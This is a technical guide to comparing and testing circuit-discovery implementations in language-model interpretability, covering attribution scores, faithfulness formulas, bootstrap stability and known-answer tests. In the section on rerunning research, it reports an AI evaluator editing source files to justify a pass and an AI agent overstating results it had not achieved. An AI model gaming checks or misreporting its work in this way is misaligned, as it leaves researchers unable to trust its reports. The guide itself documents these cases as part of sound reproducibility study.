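The new methods beat greedy search in four of six cases on each measure, mostly by small margins. This is weaker than the paper's claim of improvement across almost all models and tasks. Bootstrapping alone worsened CMD from 0.025 to 0.285 on the validation set for Qwen-2.5 on IOI. Integer programming found edge sets with much higher total scores, but these were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores poorly reflect the edges' true importance, so a better search helps little.

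The results for the ratio may be hard to reproduce from the paper. In the integer program, the ratio sets a minimum share of positive edges. Minimums of 60% to 90% gave exactly the same CMD as no minimum in all six cases, while minimums of 30% to 50% gave different results in at least four. If the unrestricted solution already satisfies a minimum of 90%, it also satisfies one of 30%, so the lower minimum should change nothing. The program may be falling back to the unrestricted solution when it can't meet a high minimum.

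### Measures for comparing two lists

Once the edges match by name, Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores, $x$ and $y$, follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks. Sign agreement is the share of edges with the same sign in both lists. Top-$n$ overlap is the number of edges in both top-$n$ lists, divided by $n$.

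The table below shows which differences each measure misses, using six edges with scores of 1.0, −0.6, 0.3, 0.03, 0.02 and −0.01. Each row changes the second implementation in one way. Spearman correlation and top-2 overlap use absolute scores.

| Second implementation | Pearson | Spearman | Sign agreement | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every score doubled | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
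| Last three scores −0.01, −0.02 and 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Sign of the largest score reversed | −0.31 | 1.00 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Second score −0.29 instead of −0.6 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 2 |

None of the four measures detects the doubled scores. Pearson correlation depends mostly on the few largest scores, while Spearman correlation and sign agreement weight every edge equally. In a graph with 32,491 edges, most with scores close to zero, rounding noise can lower the latter two without affecting the circuit. They are more useful when computed only on edges above the noise floor.

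The measures can also rank two methods differently. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG beats EAP on Pearson correlation with exact patching, but generally beats it on top-n overlap only when $n$ is below about 50.

Top-n overlap is easy to misread because it depends on $n$. Two random sets of 500 edges from GPT-2 small would overlap by about 1.5% on average, while two random sets of half the edges would overlap by 50%. Some papers report intersection over union, which divides the number of shared edges by the number of edges in at least one set. Two circuits of 500 edges that share 400 have an overlap of 80% but an intersection over union of 400/600, or about 67%.

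For checking code, the largest difference on any named edge is more informative than all four, once the teams have divided out any known constant factor. It reveals every change in the table, including the doubling if no convention accounts for it, and it shows which edge to start debugging from.

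## Variation from the prompts and from the evaluation

Two teams running the same correct code can get different circuits if they score different prompts. They can also report different faithfulness for the same circuit if they evaluate it differently. Neither difference is evidence of a bug, so it helps to know how large such differences usually are before blaming an implementation.

### One edge on many prompts

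In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) patched edges of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, on IOI and the greater-than task. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. For EAP scores, it was often larger than the mean, and they attribute the extra spread to approximation error.

Averaging removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. An error of that size hardly matters for an edge far above the cutoff, but it can move an edge near the cutoff into or out of the circuit.

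### The same code on resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues tested how much the circuits change by running EAP-IG with its library's default settings on three models and three tasks. They drew 100 bootstrap datasets from the original prompts, found a circuit on each, and compared every pair of circuits. They also repeated the experiment with newly generated datasets.

The table gives the average Jaccard index (intersection over union) and the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. "Agreement" means subject-verb agreement.

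| Model and task | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
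| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Only the circuit for GPT-2 small on agreement meets this threshold, and it seems to consist of a single edge, judging by the sizes they list for the same method.

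Most of their other circuits are also tiny, which makes the 0.8 threshold hard to reach. If two seven-edge circuits each have one edge the other lacks, they share six of eight distinct edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.75. Two 500-edge circuits could each have 55 edges the other lacks and still score just above 0.8.

Many of the circuits also fail to reproduce the model's behaviour, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce it. On IOI, the bootstrap circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagree with the model on 66% of prompts. GPT-2 small on IOI is the best example of a working circuit that still varies, with an index of 0.67 and an error of 11%.

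The gap between the bootstrap and the new datasets is odd, because a bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new prompts and should give similar results when the datasets are of the same size and kind. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuit error also falls from 0.66 to 0.15, so the two experiments probably differ in more than the resampling.

On the five combinations of model and task that both experiments cover, paraphrasing the prompts gave an average Jaccard index of 0.80, against 0.43 for the bootstrap. The bootstrap's overall average is higher, at 0.56, because it includes subject-verb agreement, which the paraphrasing experiment left out. On the shared combinations, the circuit error was 0.15 with paraphrasing and 0.16 with new datasets. Including subject-verb agreement raises the error with new datasets to 0.30, which makes paraphrasing seem to halve it.

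### The same prompts with different settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and compared seven combinations of scoring formula, aggregation (sum or median) and replacement activation (corrupted or mean). For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the greater-than task, six of the seven circuits had an error of 0.19 or 0.20, but their edges differed widely. The lowest overlap with the median circuit, which they used as the reference point for the seven, was 0.086.

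Some of that difference comes from circuit size. The two circuits have 10 and 28 edges and share three. Even if the larger one contained all ten edges of the smaller, the index would be only 0.36. Llama-3.2-1B on IOI is an extreme case. EAP-IG gave 7 edges, and averaging the gradients of the clean and corrupted runs gave 448. Their index is 0.016, the value expected if the larger circuit contains all seven edges of the smaller. Two teams should therefore agree on the number of edges before comparing circuits.

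The choice of corruption also affects the circuit. In an experiment that corrupted inputs to GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the embeddings, the circuits changed with the strength of the noise. Relative to its average, the Jaccard index varied most at a noise level of about 0.2.

### CEAP, a steadier score

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to the way EAP-IG weights its gradients. EAP-IG gives the gradient at each blend of the two prompts the same weight, even if the source's output barely moves on that step. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), weights each gradient by how far the output actually moves:

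$$s(u \to v) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left(z_u^{k+1} - z_u^{k}\right)\cdot \nabla_v^{k} M$$

Here $z_u^k$ is the source's output on blend $k$, and $\nabla_v^k M$ is the gradient at the target's input on the same blend.

Suppose the metric is $a^2$ and $a$ rises from 1 to 3 over the first half of the path, then stays at 3. The gradient averages 4 over the first half and 6 over the second, or 5 overall. EAP-IG with many steps multiplies this average by the change in $a$, giving 2 × 5 = 10. CEAP leaves out the second half, where $a$ doesn't change, and gives 2 × 4 = 8, the true effect.

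Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks components in the order of their exact patching effects when the metric is a sum of separate terms, one for each component, which EAP-IG doesn't always do. The proof doesn't cover components that interact. In the earlier example $M = ab$, CEAP and EAP-IG both score $a$ at 4, although its exact effect is 2.

The comparison of CEAP with EAP-IG covered GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. For each of three tasks, it used four sets of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000, and circuits were compared separately for each sentence template. Overall, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful. Both methods used 200 steps, while Hanna and colleagues use five, so the result may not hold in the usual setting.

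### Different templates, different circuits

A better score doesn't remove the variation from prompt wording. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups depending on the template, and the groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also differed by template in Pythia-160M and in the other two tasks.

In the template "The [noun] from the [noun]", the verb agrees with the first noun, so the model has to carry that noun's number to the end of the prompt. In "The [noun] that the [noun]", the verb agrees with the last noun, whose number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. This difference could explain some of the separation between the groups.

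Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can have countless templates. This goes further than their experiments, which used small models and a few dozen templates. They also tested models trained to have few non-zero weights, in the hope that these would use one circuit for all templates. The overlap between templates rose as the models became sparser, but so did the overlap between unrelated tasks, so the rise may not mean that the models had merged their circuits.

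The high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrasing doesn't necessarily contradict this. They compared circuits from whole datasets, and averaging over several phrasings can hide differences between them. A comparison of two implementations needs the same list of templates in the same proportions, because specifying only the same task isn't precise enough.

### Two formulas for faithfulness

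Scores and circuits are only part of what teams compare. They also compare faithfulness, and here too one name covers several calculations. Let $M(x)$ be the full model's metric on the clean prompt, $M(x')$ its metric on the corrupted prompt, and $M_C(x)$ the circuit's metric on the clean prompt, with everything outside the circuit ablated. The usual normalised formula is

$$\Phi = \frac{M_C(x) - M(x')}{M(x) - M(x')}$$

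The original IOI study used the simpler ratio $M_C(x)/M(x)$. If the full model scores 3.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted prompt, and the circuit scores 2.4 on the clean prompt, the simple ratio is 80% and the normalised ratio is 85%.

Wu and colleagues got infinite values when they used KL divergence as the metric for Pythia-160M, because some of the model's probabilities were so small that they rounded to zero, even in double precision. Computing log-probabilities directly, without computing the probabilities first, avoids this.

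### Six choices in an ablation

Miller and colleagues did the main study of how the evaluation affects the result. They describe an ablation by six choices, and no two of the seven earlier studies they compare used the same combination.

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, MLPs, neurons, features | Heads |
| Component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
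| Value | Activation from another prompt, mean, zero, or noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore clean activations in a corrupted run | Corrupt |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside |

The last two choices interact. A team can test whether a circuit is sufficient by corrupting everything outside it in a clean run, or by restoring the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run. If the team ablates edges in the first test, information from the clean prompt reaches the output only through the circuit. In the second test, the restored activations can also affect the output through edges outside the circuit.

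The original IOI study reported that its circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit under other settings and got scores above 100% and below 0%. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Ablating at every token position lowered it. Using activations from other prompts instead of mean activations also lowered it, though the drop was statistically significant only when ablating nodes.

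The original study describes its circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so an edge-level test at those positions most closely matches its hypothesis. That test gave a median well above 100%. A circuit can score above 100% when the ablation removes components that make the right answer less likely.

The score also depended on smaller details. It rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations, and the original study used only about seven per template. It was also higher when the prompt named the two people in one order than in the other. A team trying to reproduce the 87% therefore needs the original prompts used to compute the means, as well as the circuit.

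Later experiments by Méloux and colleagues support the broader point on a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Replacing a single mean with a separate mean for each token position raised the circuit error on the greater-than task from 0.19 to 0.41. The change also produced a different circuit, so the evaluation alone may not explain the increase.

### Averaging before or after dividing

Teams that agree on all six choices can still average over prompts differently. The original IOI study averaged the logit differences over prompts and then divided, which gives a ratio of means. Dividing on each prompt and then averaging gives a mean of ratios instead. The table shows both for two prompts.

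| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 80% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |
| Average | 2.05 | 1.85 | 90% (ratio of means) or 290% (mean of ratios) |

The circuit's logit difference is off from the full model's by 0.8 on prompt 1 and by only 0.4 on prompt 2. But prompt 2 gets a score of 500%, because the score is divided by the full model's logit difference, which is very small on that prompt. On the real IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that the mean of ratios was substantially higher than the ratio of means. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent.

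A ratio of means is more stable, but errors on different prompts can cancel. If two prompts have equal logit differences and scores of 150% and 50%, the result is a perfect 100%. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend examining the worst cases too. They take the wide spread between prompts as a sign that the IOI circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Wu and colleagues give a more benign explanation for the extreme scores. They define unfaithfulness as $|1 - \Phi|$ and find that it is highest on prompts where the full model's metric hardly changes between the clean and corrupted versions. The plain difference between the circuit and the model tends to be smaller on those prompts than on others. On one agreement prompt, unfaithfulness rises from 0.267 with a 31-edge circuit to about 80 with a larger one, although adding edges should bring a circuit closer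 to the model.

Besides shrinking the denominator, a weak behaviour changes how the total is divided among the edges. The most important edges contribute much less than usual, while the many minor edges contribute almost as much as they usually do. Suppose the top edges contribute 3.6 and the rest 0.4 on a strong prompt, but 0.5 and 0.3 on a weak one. A circuit made of the top edges then captures 90% of the total on the strong prompt and about 63% on the weak one.

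This changes how to interpret the outliers that Miller and colleagues found, but it doesn't fully resolve their concern. They also report a wide spread in the middle half of the prompts, where near-zero denominators should matter less, and Wu and colleagues studied circuits that CEAP had selected, not the hand-made IOI circuit. Reporting the absolute difference $|M_C(x) - M(x)|$ for each prompt next to the ratio would show which explanation applies.

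### A compiled model with two correct circuits

The correct circuit can depend on the ablation even when researchers know exactly what algorithm the model runs. Miller and colleagues found this in a model built with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. The program outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x".

The disputed edge runs from the input to an attention head, and the head uses only the token positions it carries. Those positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, and the edge is left out of the circuit. Replacing the activation with zeros destroys the position information, so under that method the edge is included.

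Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods against a reference circuit defined by zero ablation, and none recovered it fully. All three methods instead replace activations with those from other prompts, or approximate doing so. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit that matched this kind of ablation, and adapted two of the methods to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly. The earlier failure was due partly to the choice of reference circuit.

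### Rerunning finished research

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, looked at whether whole projects give the same results when rerun. They built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads a project's report, runs its code and tries to reproduce its results. They applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research. Twenty came from AI agents, which had either replicated a known result or investigated an open question, and ten were repositories written by people.

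One replication concerned a circuit for predicting acronyms. The AI agent that wrote the replication reported a logit correlation of 0.66 as a measure of the circuit's quality, while MechEvalAgent got 0.72 in the rerun. The two circuits overlapped, and the discrepancy appeared in all three evaluation runs. The scores differed because the original code used only the first 20 examples, an undisclosed restriction, while the rerun used the full dataset.

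The difference between 0.66 and 0.72 is well within sampling error. If each example contributed one pair of logits, a correlation of 0.66 from 20 examples would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.85. Not disclosing the subset was a reporting failure, but the difference is not evidence that either calculation was wrong.

Another replication, on IOI, concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, even though its circuit's logit difference was −4.2% of the model's. Among the human-written projects, one repository lacked the code for two reported experiments, and another had a notebook that wouldn't open.

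Over 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check. Most of the projects weren't written by people, and the checks included minor matters such as redundant code and errors that the author fixed a few lines later. A check counted as failed if it failed in any of three runs. The 90% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how many published circuits are wrong.

The evaluator had faults too. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, and it occasionally altered code it was supposed to copy exactly. Bai and colleagues report over 80% agreement with human experts, but the experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them reviewed each project. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems the experts identified, plus 51 they missed.

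### Resampling both implementations together

When two teams use different prompts, they can't tell how much of the gap between their scores comes from the code. Running both implementations on the same prompts removes the difference caused by the prompts. A paired bootstrap then shows how much the remaining gap depends on which prompts the teams chose.

1. Run both implementations on the same $N$ prompt pairs and save each edge's score for every pair, before any averaging.
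2. Draw $N$ pairs at random with replacement.
3. Average the scores of the drawn pairs separately for each implementation, using the same draw for both.
4. Record the difference in each edge's average, or select both circuits and record their overlap.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose an edge scores 0.20 and 1.00 on two prompts in the first implementation, and 0.22 and 1.02 in the second. If both implementations use the same draw of two prompts, their averages always differ by 0.02. For example, the averages are 0.20 and 0.22 if the draw contains the first prompt twice, and 1.00 and 1.02 if it contains the second twice. With a separate draw for each implementation, the difference could range from −0.78 to 0.82.

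The general formula for the variance of the difference between the two averages is

$$\text{Var}(\bar a - \bar b) = \frac{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b}{N}$$

Here $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations of the edge's scores across prompts in the two implementations, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores. With both standard deviations at 0.5 and 100 prompts per implementation, drawing the prompts separately ($\rho = 0$) gives a standard error of 0.071 for the difference in mean scores, and a gap of 0.03 would be too small to detect. If both implementations use the same prompts and their scores have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error is 0.0071, and the same gap would be about four standard errors.

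The resampling reuses the saved scores, so it needs no further model runs. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, the scores take about 130 MB in fp32. Code that sums scores within a batch has to save each prompt's scores before summing them. The clean and corrupted prompts of a pair must stay together, and if the dataset has several templates, resampling within each template keeps their proportions fixed.

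If the circuit is fixed, the team handles faithfulness the same way, by saving the numerator and denominator for each prompt and recomputing the ratio of means on each draw. If the team selects a new circuit on each draw, it has to run the model again to measure that circuit's faithfulness.

For circuits, it helps to compare the overlap between the two implementations on the same draw of prompts with the overlap between two draws under the same implementation. If the first is 0.95 and the second is 0.67, switching implementations changes the circuit less than switching prompts does, and a conclusion that holds on new prompts will probably also hold under the other implementation.

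A gap between implementations can come from a bug even when it is much smaller than the spread between prompts. The constant gap of 0.02 in the example, for instance, still has a cause in the code or the settings.

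## Testing one implementation against known answers

Two implementations can return the same scores and both be wrong, because they may share a mistaken formula or a faulty library. So each one needs its own tests, on cases where the correct answer is already known from the mathematics. Most of these tests take only a few model runs on one pair of prompts.

### Identical prompts

If the code receives the same prompt as both the clean and the corrupted input, no activation changes, so every EAP or EAP-IG score must be zero. The scores should be exactly zero if both runs are deterministic and use the same batch shape. A nonzero score means that the runs differ in some other way, such as in dropout, the number format or the position where the code reads activations.

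This test doesn't check the gradient, because zero times any finite gradient is zero. Code that mistakenly uses the clean activations for both runs also passes, but checking that two different prompts give non-zero scores would catch that mistake. The test doesn't apply to mean or zero baselines, which can give non-zero scores whatever the corrupted prompt is.

### Finite differences

A gradient predicts how the metric responds to a small nudge, so one can check it by nudging the activation and rerunning the model. For a direction $u$ and a small step $\epsilon$,

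$$u \cdot \nabla M(z) \approx \frac{M(z + \epsilon u) - M(z - \epsilon u)}{2\epsilon}$$

For the metric $a^2$ at $a = 1$, a step of 0.01 gives (1.0201 − 0.9801)/0.02 = 2, which is the correct gradient.

PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026) describes a checker that nudges one coordinate at a time, which takes two forward passes per coordinate, or 1,536 for a vector of 768 numbers. A faster version nudges all the coordinates at once in a random direction $u$. This takes only two passes but doesn't show which coordinate is wrong. If $u$ is instead the change in a source's output, and the nudge is applied to the target's input, the estimated derivative should equal the edge's EAP score.

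The check needs double precision because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. For metric values near 3.0, neighbouring fp32 numbers are about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart. With a step of 10⁻⁶, rounding the two values can shift the estimated slope by up to 0.12 in fp32, but only by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in double precision. Caffe2's *Python API* prints an older version of PyTorch's checker, which uses that step by default and warns that the check will likely fail at lower precision.

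Changing the step size helps identify the cause of a mismatch. As the step shrinks, an error from curvature shrinks, a rounding error grows, and an error from a bug such as a doubled gradient hardly changes. *JLence*, a personal project that computes averaged gradients in language models, shows the rounding pattern on Gemma-2-9B in fp32. The error was 0.5% with a step of 0.1, 7% with 0.01 and 33% with 0.001.

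A finite-difference test can miss a misplaced hook. In the earlier $3r$ example, where an MLP adds $2r$ to a stream carrying $r$, the correct gradient for an edge into the MLP is 2. If the code reads the gradient on the stream and the test nudges the stream at the same point, both give 3 and the test passes.

The check can also fail on correct code that deliberately changes the gradient. If a method freezes normalisation scales or attention patterns, the nudged runs have to hold them at their recorded values too.

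### Shrinking the change

Shrinking the change in activation separates approximation error from a bug, as in the earlier example where $a$ moved only from 1 to 1.01. Repeating the comparison with changes of several sizes gives a pattern to check against.

Write $\delta$ for the full change in activation, $\hat\Delta$ for the score and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives. If the code applies only a fraction $s$ of the change, the ratio of true effect to score is

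$$\frac{M(z + s\delta) - M(z)}{s\hat\Delta} = 1 + s\,\frac{\delta^\top H \delta}{2\hat\Delta} + \cdots$$

For $a^2$ with $a$ going from 1 to 3, the ratio is exactly $1 + s$. The last column of the table shows the ratio for code that counts the gradient twice.

| $s$ | True effect | Score | Ratio | Ratio with a doubled gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
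| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.0404 | 0.04 | 1.01 | 0.505 |

At full size, the faulty code gives the same result as exact patching, so the error shows up only with smaller changes. A reversed sign would make the ratio approach −1. For edges with scores near zero, the ratio is unstable, so one can check the gap instead, which should fall to about a quarter when $s$ halves. In the example, it falls from 0.04 at $s = 0.1$ to 0.01 at $s = 0.05$.

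EAP-IG needs a different version of this test. Scaling down one source's change doesn't move the points where EAP-IG takes its gradients, so the ratio need not approach 1. Replacing the corrupted prompt with a blend close to the clean one, and recomputing everything from there, fixes this. For example, take $M = ab$, where both inputs go from 1 to 3. If the blend is a fraction $s$ of the way from the clean prompt to the corrupted one, the true effect of $a$ is $2s$ and its EAP-IG score with many steps is $2s(1+s)$. Their ratio, $1/(1+s)$, approaches 1 as $s$ shrinks.

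The patching code should be separate from the code that reads gradients. If the same code places both the patch and the gradient hook, it can put both in the same wrong place, so the check can miss the error. In the $3r$ example, a patch made directly at the MLP's input has two-thirds of the effect that the misplaced gradient predicts, however small the change.

### Sums over edges

EAP scores also have to add up within a single run. Before normalisation, a target's input $x_v$ is the sum of the outputs of all its sources, plus constants. The constants are the same on both prompts, so the change in the input is the sum of the changes in the sources. Every edge into the target uses the same gradient, $\nabla_v M$, so

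$$\sum_u s(u \to v) = \sum_u (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\nabla_v M = (x'_v - x_v)\cdot\nabla_v M$$

This holds for changes of any size, because it involves no approximation. Suppose three sources change by (−2, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, −2), and the gradient is (0.5, −1). The scores are −1.0, −0.5 and 2.25, which add up to 0.75. The input changes by (−0.5, −1), and its product with the gradient is also 0.75.

GPT-2 small has 445 targets: the 12 MLPs, the logits, and three inputs for each of the 144 heads. Checking one sum per target covers all 32,491 edges. The test has to use signed scores for each prompt and token position, before the code takes absolute values or averages. With a zero baseline, the constants don't cancel and need a separate term.

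Reading the target's input at the hook that supplies the gradient helps catch a misplaced hook. If that hook is after the normalisation layer by mistake, the input there won't equal the sum of the sources, and the test will usually fail. The test also detects sources that the code omits, counts twice or scales wrongly, and edges that don't exist in the model, such as those from Pythia's heads to the MLP in the same layer. It doesn't detect a wrong gradient value, because that value appears on both sides of the equation.

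Summing over an edge's other end gives a second test. A source affects the metric only through the targets that read it, so the gradient at its output is the sum of the gradients at those targets. The scores of its outgoing edges must therefore add up to

$$\sum_v s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\nabla_{z_u} M$$

In the $3r$ example, the correct gradients are 2 through the MLP and 1 directly to the output, which add up to 3. With the hook on the wrong branch, the gradients add up to 4.

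The table shows which tests catch each of six bugs. These results apply when the finite-difference test makes its nudge at the code's own hook and the shrinking test uses separate patching code but the same saved activations.

| Bug | Identical prompts | Finite differences | Shrinking change | Incoming sum | Outgoing sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every gradient doubled | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
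| MLP gradient read on the stream | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| One source omitted | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Scores of two sources swapped at one target | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| All corrupted activations read one position late | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Metric uses the wrong answer token | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

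None of these tests catches the last bug, because they all use the metric without checking it. The only way to find the bug is to read the prompts, the answer tokens and a few metric values.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients has a sum of its own. Let the input move in a straight line from the clean embeddings $x$ to the corrupted ones $x'$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. At each point the metric changes at the rate $(x' - x)\cdot\nabla M$. Integrating this rate over the whole path gives the total change:

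$$(x' - x)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla M\big(x + \alpha(x' - x)\big)\,d\alpha = M(x') - M(x)$$

The left-hand side is the sum of the scores of all the inputs. In EAP-IG, the matching scores are those of the edges that leave the embeddings, so with enough steps they must add up to the loss on the corrupted prompt minus the loss on the clean one. The scores of the edges into the logits need not add up to that difference, because EAP-IG multiplies each activation's whole change by an average gradient, and activations inside the model don't change evenly along the path. CEAP weights each step's gradient by the activation's change on that step, so its scores should add up to the difference at the logits too.

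Even correct code leaves a gap when it uses few steps. For $a^2$, the published EAP-IG rule gives a score of 7.2 with five steps and 7.96 with 100. If the gap levels off well above rounding error as steps increase, the likely causes are a wrong endpoint, a missing factor or a gradient that doesn't flow through part of the model. The sum can't show whether the code assigned the right score to each token.

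### Attribution graphs

The corresponding test for an attribution graph is whether the edges into each feature, plus any biases, add up to the feature's input. *One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post, tests this on a toy cross-layer transcoder with eight layers and 96 features per layer. In double precision, the largest mismatch was 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error.

Passing this test doesn't mean the graph predicts interventions well. When the author suppressed a feature in layer 1 of the same toy model, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of 0.997 one layer later, 0.796 after two layers and 0.483 after six. Holding the normalisation scales fixed removed only about 5% of the squared error after two layers. Most of the rest arose because about 20 of the 96 features in each layer crossed their threshold and switched on or off. Real transcoders may behave differently,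 because the toy model has no attention and about 40% of its features are active, far more than in a sparse dictionary.

The sum also comes out right with the wrong transcoder, because the error nodes absorb the mistake.

All edges run from earlier layers to later ones, so high enough powers of the influence matrix must be zero. In the post's toy example, this happened at the eighth power. If it never happens, the graph contains a loop, so at least one edge points backwards.

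### DeepLIFT and unregistered layers

DeepLIFT, an older attribution method, replaces the gradient of each nonlinear operation with the ratio of its output change to its input change. When $a$ rises from 1 to 3, $a^2$ rises by 8, so the ratio is 8/2 = 4 and the score is 4 × 2 = 8, the full change in output. Over a whole network, the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a reference input.

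Implementations usually keep a list of the layer types that need this special rule. If a layer's type is missing from the list, the layer keeps its ordinary gradient and the scores no longer add up to the correct total. In the $a^2$ example, the score would be 4 instead of 8.

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* demonstrates the problem on a network that predicts where a protein binds to DNA. One of the model's outputs went through a custom layer that multiplied each logit by its softmax probability. With 20 reference sequences, the sums were off by 0.66 to 1.40. Registering the layer as nonlinear reduced the errors to around 10⁻⁷.

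Captum, another attribution library, produced scores that looked the same as tangermeme's faulty ones but gave no warning, so comparing the two libraries would have suggested that both were right. The faulty scores also looked plausible. They highlighted the right letters for a strong binding pattern but exaggerated their importance, and for a weaker pattern they highlighted letters that no longer stood out after the fix.

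The sum test can also fail when the scores are correct. In one test, Captum's scores were correct, but it reported errors of magnitude 2.3 to 3.8 because it summed them after applying a custom correction. For the same reason, EAP scores have to be summed before they are rescaled or converted to absolute values.

tangermeme gives a useful example of telling rounding from a bug. For an output with no unregistered layer, errors were below 2 × 10⁻⁷ on a CPU but reached 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ on a GPU. In double precision, both fell below 10⁻¹⁵. An error from an unregistered layer would barely have moved. RelP and layer-wise relevance propagation also attach rules to operations, so they can fail in a similar way.

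### AutoCircuit's equality test

A team can also test a fast implementation against a slow one that is easier to read. auto_circuit has a fast EAP method that takes one gradient with respect to a mask on every edge, and it checks that the results exactly equal those of the reference function.

The comparison is a strong check on the mask code, which computes each score differently from the reference. It can't reveal errors in what the two versions share, including the model, edge list, prompts and metric function. It also depends on the reference being correct, so the reference needs its own finite-difference and sum tests. Teams that use this comparison should allow for rounding differences, since the two versions may add the same products in a different order.

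### The J-lens replication

Another way to get a known answer is to choose settings that reduce a method to a simpler one. For example, EAP-IG with one step must match EAP. Models compiled with Tracr can extend known-answer tests to whole circuits, although the right circuit in these models depends on the ablation.

A 2026 replication of the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, used both a reduction test and finite differences. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It translates a residual stream vector into a list of words that the model is disposed to produce, now or later in the text. An older method, the logit lens, applies the final normalisation and unembedding directly to the vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$. The J-lens first multiplies the vector by a matrix $J_\ell$:

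$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. $J_\ell$ holds the derivatives of the final residual stream with respect to the stream at layer $\ell$, averaged over token positions and prompts. The J-lens code depends on the same hooks and gradients as circuit attribution, although the J-lens doesn't score edges.

The replication implemented the method for GPT-2 small and medium. With $J_\ell$ set to the identity matrix, its output matched the logit lens exactly. In double precision, its gradients matched finite differences with a maximum relative error of 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. The replication then measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

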